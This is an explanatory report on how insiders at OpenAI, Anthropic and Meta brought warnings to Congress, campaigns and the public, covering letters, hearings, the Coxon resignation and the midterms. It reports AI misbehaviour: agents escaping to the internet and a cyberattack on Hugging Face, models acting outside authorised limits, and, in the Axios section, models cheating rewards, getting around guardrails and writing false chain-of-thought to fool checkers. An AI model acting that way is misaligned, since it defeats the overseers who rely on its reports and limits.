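On 1 July 2024, lawyers for anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the company's restrictive contracts. Senator Chuck Grassley's office obtained a copy, and The Washington Post reported on the letter on 13 July. The day before, the Post had published employees' accounts of rushed safety tests on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. Within four weeks, eight members of Congress had written to Sam Altman in three letters.

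| Who wrote | What they mainly asked | Deadline | Public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Schatz and four other senators, 22 July | 12 questions on safety promises, exit contracts, security and outside testing | 13 August | A letter from OpenAI on 31 July |
| Chuck Grassley, 1 August | Three questions on contracts, employees' requests to talk to federal authorities, and SEC investigations | 15 August | None has turned up |
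| Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, 8 August | Five sets of questions on the staff hotline, contracts, safety reviews and Altman's investments | 22 August | None has turned up |

All three letters drew on much the same reports, but for different purposes. Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and his colleagues were mainly interested in OpenAI's public promises. They asked whether it would honour its commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on safety research, and whether it would stop using access to share sales to punish critics. Their letter cites five news articles as evidence for its opening concerns (Office of Sen. Schatz, 2024).

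Grassley, a Republican, concentrated on the contracts and wrote that he had been raising the alarm about restrictive non-disclosure agreements for more than a decade (Grassley, 2024). His staff had spoken to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and requested records before he escalated with a public letter. He signed it as the senior Republican on the Budget Committee, a minority position that gave him no power to demand the records.

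His most pointed question was how often employees had asked OpenAI for permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. The whistleblowers alleged that their contracts required this permission. Any requests would show that staff had taken the requirement seriously, but a lack of requests would prove much less, because someone who read the clause might have decided not to ask.

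Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, also raised concerns about Altman's personal finances. They cited reporting that he had investments worth at least $2.8 billion, including stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI. They argued that these investments could encourage him to release products quickly, which made it more important that employees could speak up.

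OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered Schatz's group almost two weeks early. Warren and Trahan quoted and summarised parts of his reply in the letter published by the Office of Sen. Warren (2024). Kwon told the senators that:

- OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in March 2024;
- its handbook let employees report to any government agency;
- it had voided the non-disparagement terms of all current and former employees;
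- it was moving towards an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next model.

OpenAI gave the senators a broader written commitment on non-disparagement than it had given former staff two months earlier, in May, when it excluded those whose clauses were mutual. It also told the senators that it had updated its documents and contacted employees again in July. It isn't clear whether it did so before or after the complaint became public, so it may or may not have been responding to the publicity.

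OpenAI disputed the reports about testing. A spokesperson told the Post, "We didn't cut corners on our safety process," though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff*, 2024).

Warren and Trahan used Kwon's reply to ask how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what had happened as a result, and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone who used the hotline. OpenAI still doesn't publish these figures.

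Warren and Trahan's letter also shows how an insider's account can change when others repeat it. They wrote that the employees' open letter announced that its signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". This was Daniel Kokotajlo's explanation for his own resignation. The open letter was addressed to AI companies in general and made no such announcement. The mistake attributed one man's judgement to a group, but it didn't affect the lawmakers' questions.

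The complaint also influenced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with Schatz among its original co-sponsors.

### What Casar asked OpenAI

Casar wrote to Altman three times in 2026, twice with colleagues.

| Letter | Who signed | What they asked for | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | 29 House Democrats | The logs of the Hugging Face attack and answers to 23 questions | 24 August | A reply on 31 August, without the logs |
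| 2 September | Casar alone | Full answers to the August questions | 15 September | None has turned up |
| 29 October | 20 House Democrats | Answers to 11 sets of questions, and promises about whistleblowers and a pause | 13 November | None has turned up |

The two OpenAI employees who had warned about poor monitoring had not yet spoken publicly when Casar and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the August letter, so the lawmakers had to rely on company statements and news reports. The press release from Rep. Casar's office, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), lists the question about earlier warnings among the main questions.

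Two questions in the full text, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), gave OpenAI a clear opportunity to mention the employees' emails. Question 6 asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it about the risk of such an incident. Question 8 asked whether OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it didn't monitor by default, as the press had reported.

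OpenAI's reply pointed to a conference presentation, its own blog post, the METR and Redwood Research analysis, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Casar (2026) called this "insufficient" two days later. He listed nine matters that remained open, including:

- how many times models had reached the internet without authorisation;
- whether anyone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests;
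- how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety framework;
- whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident.

Casar's list didn't include the question about warnings. It became prominent again only in the October letter, after The New York Times had published the two employees' account. The lawmakers had asked the right question at the start, but they needed the insiders to learn what the answer had left out.

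OpenAI would be reading "such an incident" narrowly if it argued that an email about weak monitoring is not a warning of one, especially with question 8 on the same page. Casar was a little harsh on the rest of the reply, though. The published reports answered some of his questions, such as what the agents were trying to achieve. OpenAI also has a decent reason not to publish complete logs of a successful cyberattack, since other attackers could learn from them. A committee could examine the logs privately, but OpenAI had no duty to give them to a member of the minority.

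Casar sent Anthropic a similar letter in August about its own security lapses, with a similar result. He complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) that the company had not fully answered most of his questions. Anthropic had not addressed how often its models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year.

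By the October letter, the treatment of insiders had become the main subject. According to Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, the lawmakers asked what the three dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

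In the letter's opening sentence, which Constantin quotes, the lawmakers express concern that OpenAI dismissed "apparent whistleblowers" because they had shared information with an outside safety group. "Apparent" is a sensible precaution, because nobody has established whether the researchers made protected disclosures. But the lawmakers treat OpenAI's motive as settled, and it is also disputed. OpenAI said in a public statement, reported by CBS News, that its decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The lawmakers record this denial later in the letter, and their questions would help establish the facts. It would have been more accurate to write that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers in a dispute over sensitive information.

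OpenAI may have answered privately, but Casar's office would probably have published a second reply, since it published the August one within two days. The October letter also relied on the August reply, which suggests that the September deadline had produced nothing better.

On 16 November, three days after the last deadline, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. These partly provide the independent oversight that the lawmakers wanted. However, according to thezvi, OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises made to President Trump. There is no evidence that Casar's letter influenced them.

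### What hearings have produced

A hearing lets lawmakers ask a former employee follow-up questions and puts the testimony on the official record. It also lets the former employee address the public without a newspaper deciding what to print.

Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders and David Evan Harris testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2024). Toner had been on OpenAI's board, Mitchell had worked at Google AI, and Harris was an adviser on technology and democracy in California. Saunders was the only former OpenAI employee among the four. He had signed the Right to Warn letter and had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, according to *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024).

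Saunders told the senators that "security was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024). Almost two years later, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI accepted that it needed to move faster on security. Senators had heard about the general problem from an insider well before the attack, though his testimony didn't predict it.

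The subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, convened the hearing together, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Office of Sen. Blumenthal). *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Whistleblower Network News, 2024) reports that the discussion covered the need for such protections. Hawley later co-sponsored Grassley's bill, but the SEC complaint had already drawn Grassley to the subject, so it's hard to know how much the hearing added.

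#### Meta and China

By 2025 Republicans controlled the Senate, and Hawley chaired his own subcommittee. Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook policy director, testified before it that April. She alleged that Meta had worked "hand in glove" with the Chinese Communist Party to build and test censorship tools and had helped China develop AI for its military (McKinnon, 2026, *Hawley Investigates Meta’s Treatment of Whistleblower Who Alleged China Ties*). Meta rejected her account at the time.

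Hawley immediately invited Zuckerberg to testify under oath, according to the Office of Sen. Hawley's *‘We Look Forward to Hearing the Truth’* (2025). He also told the news site NOTUS that senators might refer Zuckerberg to the Justice Department because his earlier statements to Congress about China had been "at best highly misleading". Blumenthal was just as critical.

Grassley, by then chair of the full Judiciary Committee, wrote to Meta on 14 April 2025 about its reported efforts to silence Wynn-Williams. He asked how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities or Congress, much as he had asked OpenAI the year before. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) followed up in March 2026. That July, Grassley (2026) wrote that Meta had still not fully answered, 15 months after his original request.

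A company can easily resist a chair's letter if the committee doesn't follow it with a subpoena, and I have found no subpoena to Meta over Wynn-Williams. On 17 July 2026, Hawley made a broader demand. He asked Meta to provide, by 14 August, its legal bills in her case, the arbitration papers, and documents from every arbitration or lawsuit against a current or former employee. He said his subcommittee was investigating whether anyone had misled Congress or obstructed its inquiry. The announcement, *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (Office of Sen. Hawley, 2026), describes Meta's treatment of her as "vile", so he had evidently already judged part of the dispute.

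Committee chairs can also bargain over who testifies. Grassley asked Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to appear at a hearing on children's safety planned for 28 July 2026. After the White House intervened, Grassley agreed to accept the heads of Instagram and YouTube instead, according to a Politico report described in *Casa Albă i-a ajutat pe Mark Zuckerberg și pe CEO-ul Google*, an article by the Romanian outlet HotNews.ro. In return, the White House backed a package of Grassley's bills against the online exploitation of children. Google denied asking for help, and Meta declined to comment.

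According to his spokesperson, Grassley wanted to pass laws, not generate clicks. That may have been a good choice, since a law binds companies long after the embarrassment of being questioned fades. But he gave up the chance to question the person the insiders had accused.

#### Meta and child safety

The Senate hearing on 9 September 2025 resulted from a disclosure that six current and former Meta employees made to Congress that May. They alleged that Meta had suppressed research into the dangers its products, including its virtual-reality headsets, posed to children. Two of the six, former employees Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified publicly, while the others stayed anonymous. The Washington Post had published the allegations the day before the hearing, so the senators already had the public's attention.

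Two of the four anonymous whistleblowers, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, still worked at Meta at the time. They have since identified themselves and say that Meta dismissed them for cooperating with the committee. Their lawyers made the case in a letter of 1 July 2026, which Grassley attached to his own letter. Meta told DeFriez in January that it was eliminating his job in a reorganisation, and dismissed Sevedge in May. According to the lawyers, each man had received excellent reviews and was the only person on his team to lose his job at the time.

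This account comes from the men's lawyers and doesn't prove why Meta dismissed them. Grassley presented the claims as allegations, invited Meta to correct him and asked for a response by 5 August. Because Meta is a listed company, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could protect the men for reporting to Congress, but only if they reasonably believed they were reporting fraud or a breach of SEC rules.

The lawyers' explanation of how Meta could have identified them is useful to anyone thinking of approaching Congress anonymously:

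1. The committee published their declarations without their names, but with details of their jobs and the concerns they had raised internally.
2. The Post quoted word for word from a message that a colleague had sent to DeFriez personally, and reporters showed Meta the original when they asked for comment.
3. Meta learned the titles of documents that the committee had received, and it keeps records of which employees open which files.
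4. Meta puts codes on some documents that identify the person who opened them, and at least one document that the men gave the committee had such a code.

An AI safety team may have only a few dozen members, so a description of someone's job could identify them. A committee can reduce this risk by paraphrasing documents and keeping declarations confidential, but this makes the evidence less persuasive to the public. A congressional office's promise of anonymity covers only that office's own actions, and witnesses need to know this before they hand anything over.

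### What each party wants from insiders

Republicans and Democrats both cite insiders, usually to support something they already wanted. For example, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called Coxon's posts "exhibit number 739" for passing a bill to require a kill switch in AI models. Trahan used them to argue that Congress should "get off the sidelines", and Bernie Sanders again argued for a pause. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who was working on his own AI legislation, said he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". All four appear in IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

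Coxon's supporters at Anthropic added to the pressure. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported on the reaction to the insiders' warnings that week and quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". A warning about human extinction is general enough to support almost any AI bill, so it doesn't help lawmakers choose between a kill switch and a pause. The SEC complaint, by contrast, identified particular contract terms that Congress could ban.

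The parties have differed more in their targets. Republican chairs have used insiders' reports mainly against Meta, over China, children's safety and the treatment of whistleblowers. Democrats have joined them on all three issues, but have also written most of the letters to OpenAI about safety testing. Blumenthal, for instance, demanded records from Altman after The New York Times revealed more about the rogue agents, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*.

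The White House's position may be part of the explanation. President Trump has said he wants guardrails on AI, but has warned that too much action could hold back American companies competing with China. A Republican chair who subpoenaed OpenAI might seem to be working against the president, while one who accused Meta of helping China would not.

Cybersecurity is an exception. On 3 August 2026, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing on the Hugging Face attack. *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) announced the request. The two lawmakers framed the incident as a security failure, which Congress can investigate without agreeing on how strictly to regulate AI.

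### What changes on 3 January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. They will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When the new Congress meets on 3 January, Democrats will chair the committees, choose the subjects of hearings and control most subpoenas.

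Grassley and Hawley will lose their chairmanships. As in 2024, when he wrote to OpenAI, Grassley will be able to ask for records but not compel anyone to produce them. He and Hawley could still work with Democratic chairs on whistleblower protection, where they already agree.

Casar won't automatically gain subpoena power either. He sits on the House oversight committee, but its senior Democrat, Robert Garcia, is in line to chair it. Casar would need Garcia or another chair to take up his questions. If one did, the committee could demand documents that OpenAI has so far kept private, including:

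- the emails in which the two employees warned executives, and the executives' replies;
- the investigators' report on the three dismissed researchers;
- the number of reports to the Integrity Line and what happened to them;
- the full logs of the Hugging Face attack, which the committee could examine in private.

A subpoena can also help an insider who is willing to talk. A former employee with a confidentiality agreement takes a risk by volunteering information, but is in a much stronger position if a committee orders them to testify. Lawyers call this a "friendly subpoena". It could be especially useful to the three OpenAI researchers, who may know details that support their account but can't safely publish them.

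Democrats have said they want to hear from insiders. In late November, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. Casar responded that the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees", and Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the new year to act (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*). OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

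AI safety will have to compete for the committees' time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists many planned inquiries about the chipmaker Nvidia, as well as others about surveillance and Google's dealings with schools. However, Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the Democrats' priorities.

It also isn't clear which committee would lead. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some future chairs are lobbying against one because they want to keep the subject for their own committees. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer has not taken a public position on a joint committee. A new cross-party AI caucus in the House plans to help Congress respond quickly to incidents, but as an informal group it can't issue subpoenas.

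Companies can still resist a subpoena. Most disputes end in negotiation, and a company may offer a briefing or some of the documents instead of everything the committee wants. If it refuses and the House votes to hold its executives in contempt, the Trump administration's Justice Department will decide whether to prosecute them. The president can also veto a bill, and the Democrats' new majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override him on their own.

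## How do resignations and internal warnings enter campaigns and public debate?

Politicians and campaigners mostly use insiders' warnings to support demands they were already making. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 probably drew more attention than any earlier warning from an AI employee. Within a week, the heads of four AI companies had called for slower development, and President Trump had dismissed the talk of catastrophe as a hoax. But most of the bills that politicians linked to the resignation were already in preparation, and Congress has passed none of them.

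### What Coxon said and who agreed

Coxon is a 27-year-old British mathematician who spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In his posts on X he made three main claims:

- Both companies were racing to build AI that improves itself, and were "gambling with our lives".
- The people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and some executives who sounded calm in public were afraid in private.
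- Many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, but thought they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

Coxon was more measured in interviews. He thought current AI was no threat to civilisation and called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, according to Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. In a Wall Street Journal profile, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he also rejected the label "whistleblower", saying he had revealed no company secrets and had only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private.

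Two employees still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

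Their support is good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs fairly, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs are right. Hubinger's estimate also covers ten years, while Coxon's deadline was about four years away. IBTimes Australia reported that Hubinger stressed that current models pose a relatively low risk.

### How the posts spread

The Associated Press's figure of more than 100 million people is probably a count of views, which X publishes. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the count had passed 150 million by 10 September. The number of people is unknown but must be smaller, because one person can account for several views.

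Coxon had help, and his critics have emphasized it. According to *Follow the Power*, a hostile commentary by Amuse on X, The Wall Street Journal interviewed him in advance and published its story 18 minutes before his first post. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, the group that sponsored California's SB 53, were among the first to share the posts. Coxon told the Journal that he had decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice.

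The most damaging claim came from Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, which reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with Coxon on media appearances. It cited two unnamed people and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. Coxon replied "Not at all" when the Fox News host Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All' Worked With PR*.

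He told The Washington Post, more narrowly, that he had worked with no organisation to promote the announcement before posting it. He said he had gathered about 10 people in a group chat to amplify it afterwards, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). This answer is compatible with the email, but his answer on Fox is hard to defend if Pirate Wires is right. Neither Coxon nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires' questions.

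The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere but describes him as a long-time believer in AI doom who chose his timing. The Journal's profile only partly supports this description. Coxon read about the dangers of superintelligence at school, but a former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher", and a friend had failed to talk him out of pretraining work.

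Someone about to face the world's press has good reason to hire or accept professional help. But denying it gave opponents an easy way to avoid discussing his statements about AI, which Pirate Wires did not dispute.

### What the resignation caused

The table compares what happened after 8 September with what was already under way.

| What followed | What came before | Link to the resignation |
|---|---|---|
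| On 9 September, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence | He and Representative Greg Casar had announced the bill on 3 September | New support for an old demand |
| On 9 September, Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on an AI bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar | Thune and Klobuchar introduced an earlier version in 2023 | More pressure to finish it |
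| On 9 September, California's governor signed a law on AI auditors | The legislature had already passed it | None apparent |
| On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and the heads of three other companies agreed | Amodei had signed a petition about pacing in July | Probably affected the timing |
| Sanders invited senators to a private briefing on 16 September | Sanders had been warning about AI for months | His letter cited Coxon |
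| Coxon was called to a New York City Council hearing on 5 October | The council was considering several AI bills | Direct: the speaker asked him to appear |

The dates don't support the claim in The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) that the resignation brought three senators together on one bill. Thune was already working on the bill in July and said then that it had been under way for some time, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* traces the bill to 2023. The resignation may explain why Cruz discussed the bill on daytime television.

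The best-supported effect is that a wider range of people joined the debate. Reuters found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI staff and included lawmakers who seldom take a strong position on AI. Solender counted dozens of members of Congress calling for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Congressional leaders did not change their plans, and the House had only four more working days before the election. One senior Democrat on a House committee said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility.

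Coxon's influence on the AI companies is harder to judge. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all endorsed Amodei's call four days after the resignation, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said two days before Coxon's posts that he favoured slowing down. The morning after the posts, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) was already describing companies that wanted someone else to impose a limit. The summer's hacking incidents had given the companies their own reasons to want one. Coxon probably added to the pressure on executives to speak that week and helped rivals to agree in public.

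Amodei also asked for less than Sanders did. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026).

Trump rejected the calls on 14 September. He asked on Truth Social when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a hoax. His administration had taken a similar position before Coxon's posts could have influenced it. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said, "We can't pause", because China would not.

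### Specific complaints and general alarms

Two researchers left AI companies in February 2026 with very different complaints. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned that the world was in peril and said he would turn to poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She did not object to all advertising, but she argued in a New York Times essay that the company held a record of its users' most private thoughts and would come under growing pressure to exploit it. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covered that week's departures from the two companies under one headline about researchers "warning of risks".

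A lawmaker could use Hitzig's complaint to ask OpenAI which conversations it used to choose advertisements, demand its internal rules, or write a bill forbidding the practice. OpenAI could respond by showing that it kept advertisers away from private chats. Sharma's warning contains no comparable claim that a lawmaker could investigate or a company could disprove.

Coxon's warning is closer to Sharma's. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, asked what Coxon had actually brought forward, and Amuse on X correctly points out that he produced no memo, data or hidden incident. Coxon has never claimed otherwise. The lack of specifics also explains why Amodei could largely agree with him. A company can accept a general warning without admitting wrongdoing or changing how it works, whereas a complaint about a particular test or contract forces it to confirm, deny or refuse to comment.

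General alarms have their own advantages. They need no technical explanation, don't expose the speaker to a trade-secrets lawsuit, and don't become obsolete when a company rewrites one policy. They can also reach people who would never read about exit contracts, as when the singer Sheryl Crow posted about Coxon's warning on Instagram.

Coxon did suggest some remedies, so Forlini's complaint that he had left people frightened without telling them what to do is a little unfair. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed Coxon's thread in Turkish. In it, he hoped for agreements between American AI companies and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could begin with limits on AI that improves itself. But his three years of pretraining research don't give him special authority on whether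 China would keep to such an agreement, so his proposals carry less weight than his account of what colleagues believe.

The July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* falls somewhere between the two kinds of warning. Its signers reported no wrongdoing, but they asked the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, a request it could accept or refuse. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), while Nolan gives more than 1,300. The number may have grown.

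Some company leaders signed the petition, which is unusual for one organized by staff. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. The petition is less of a whistleblower report because the people in charge already agreed with it. Their support may make it more useful to politicians, who can cite an executive's signature if the company later lobbies against a slowdown.

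The speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, has proposed paying whistleblowers a share of any fines that result from their reports of violations by AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Insiders may soon have a financial reason to report specific violations. Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, would not have been paid under the proposal because he reported no violation.

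### The Axios report of 24 November

On 24 November, Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. By the next afternoon, four senators had used it to demand action.

The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and that controlling them in internal tests had become difficult, "if not impossible". They described two causes:

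1. **Gaming rewards.** In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for passing tests. More capable models get better at winning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety guardrails.
2. **Hidden reasoning.** The most advanced internal models had sometimes left their reasoning out of the chain of thought, or had written a false version to satisfy the people checking it.

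Some of the sources thought the control problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The senators' statements, collected in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), left out most of this disagreement.

| Senator | What the senator said | How it compares with the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Kelly, Arizona | People inside the companies are "sounding the alarm", and the companies need safeguards and independent examiners now | Accurate about the alarm; both companies had recently let in some outside examiners, but by choice |
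| Brian Schatz, Hawaii | The risks are "imminent" and the alarm is "nearly universal" | Overstated: two dozen people can't show that, and they disagreed about how serious the problem was |
| Chris Van Hollen, Maryland | Big tech refuses to stop | Fair about training, but the companies had not released the models in question |
| Bernie Sanders, Vermont | AI's creators fear it could soon escape their control, so Congress must pause development | The fear matches; only some of the sources wanted to stop training |

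All four took the most alarming part of a mixed account, without inventing anything, and attached it to policies they already favoured, much as lawmakers had done with Coxon. News outlets also emphasised the most alarming part. Business Today put one group's demand, *'Stop training new models'*, in its headline and explained the disagreement in the article. Several later accounts described everyone "familiar with" the debate as staff, though people described that way need not be employees.

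Readers can't check the anonymous sources' jobs or motives, but there are reasons to take them seriously. Both companies replied that they might slow their releases, and neither denied in its published reply that the models are hard to control. Anthropic added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", IBTimes UK reported. Two days before the article, Pachocki had publicly called for industry-wide limits, and for progress beyond them to depend on how well companies understood their models' behaviour.

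The Axios report is easier to use than Coxon's posts because it describes events inside the companies. A committee could ask for every test in which a model wrote a false account of its reasoning, but not for evidence that AI will kill everyone by 2030.

### Insiders in the midterm campaigns

Coxon resigned eight weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November, and some Democrats used the reaction to criticize the Republicans who controlled Congress. Joe Morelle of New York told Axios that AI should be a top priority for the next Congress, and that Republicans "should be ashamed" of doing nothing. Greg Landsman of Ohio said that even the industry wanted regulation and that the Speaker, Mike Johnson, didn't care.

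Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stronger AI rules, criticized OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on the day the news broke. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate that spending with candidates. According to Common Dreams, the group's director, Shaunna Thomas, first said that Altman was "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". A few sentences later she said, without the "allegedly", that OpenAI was punishing insiders for their warnings, which OpenAI denies.

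Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, has received donations from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. No known statement or advert from the group responds to Coxon or the dismissed researchers, and no known Guardrails Alliance advert quotes them. The committees may have used insiders in adverts that received no coverage, but the public evidence suggests that insiders played a small role in paid campaigning and that the main replies to them came from Trump, Sacks and conservative media.

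Polls can't show that the warnings moved votes either. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September AP-NORC survey in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Without a matching survey from August, nobody can tell how much of that was due to Coxon. Sanders was already citing a poll in favour of a pause on 9 September, too soon after the posts for them to have influenced it much. The Inquirer noted that AI was also a campaign issue because voters worried about jobs and about data centres raising their electricity bills.

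Campaigners are now looking to the next Congress. In early December a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier AI development. Its demand goes far beyond Amodei's "pacing" but is close to what some of the Axios sources want.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics say that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them seem powerful, raise their own valuations and encourage rules that would favour the largest firms. The timing of the companies' warnings can look suspicious. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, both companies published warnings about the speed of AI development in June 2026, in the same fortnight that they released their most powerful models yet and filed to sell shares.

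The charge is most plausible when an executive gives the warning, since executives decide both what to say and what to release. It is much less plausible for Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before his first shares there would have vested and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He still owns OpenAI equity, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives would be unlikely to raise its value.

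Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic and probably had a financial interest in it, so this reply doesn't apply to them. But a company trying to impress investors would be very unlikely to have its own alignment lead announce that it has no plan for controlling its future products.

These fears also predate the companies' plans to sell shares. Nolan recalls a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

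Trump argued that strong regulation would ruin the companies asking for it, which conflicts with the marketing theory's assumption that they would profit. Both claims could be partly right, depending on the rule. An audit requirement might protect large firms from small competitors, while a long pause would hurt everyone selling AI.

Most of the insiders therefore seem to be sincere, but they could still be wrong. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), written after months of conversations with dozens of people inside the companies, says it would be reckless to ignore them but also calls such vague warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

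Even a sincere warning can help a company's image, so the company's actions are better evidence of its concern than the tone of its warnings. The record is mixed. Business Today reported that Anthropic delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI paused some training after the summer's incidents, but by 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

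People who play down the danger have interests too. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which would need fewer of them if they slowed down.

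## How are insiders' accounts used in court and before regulators?

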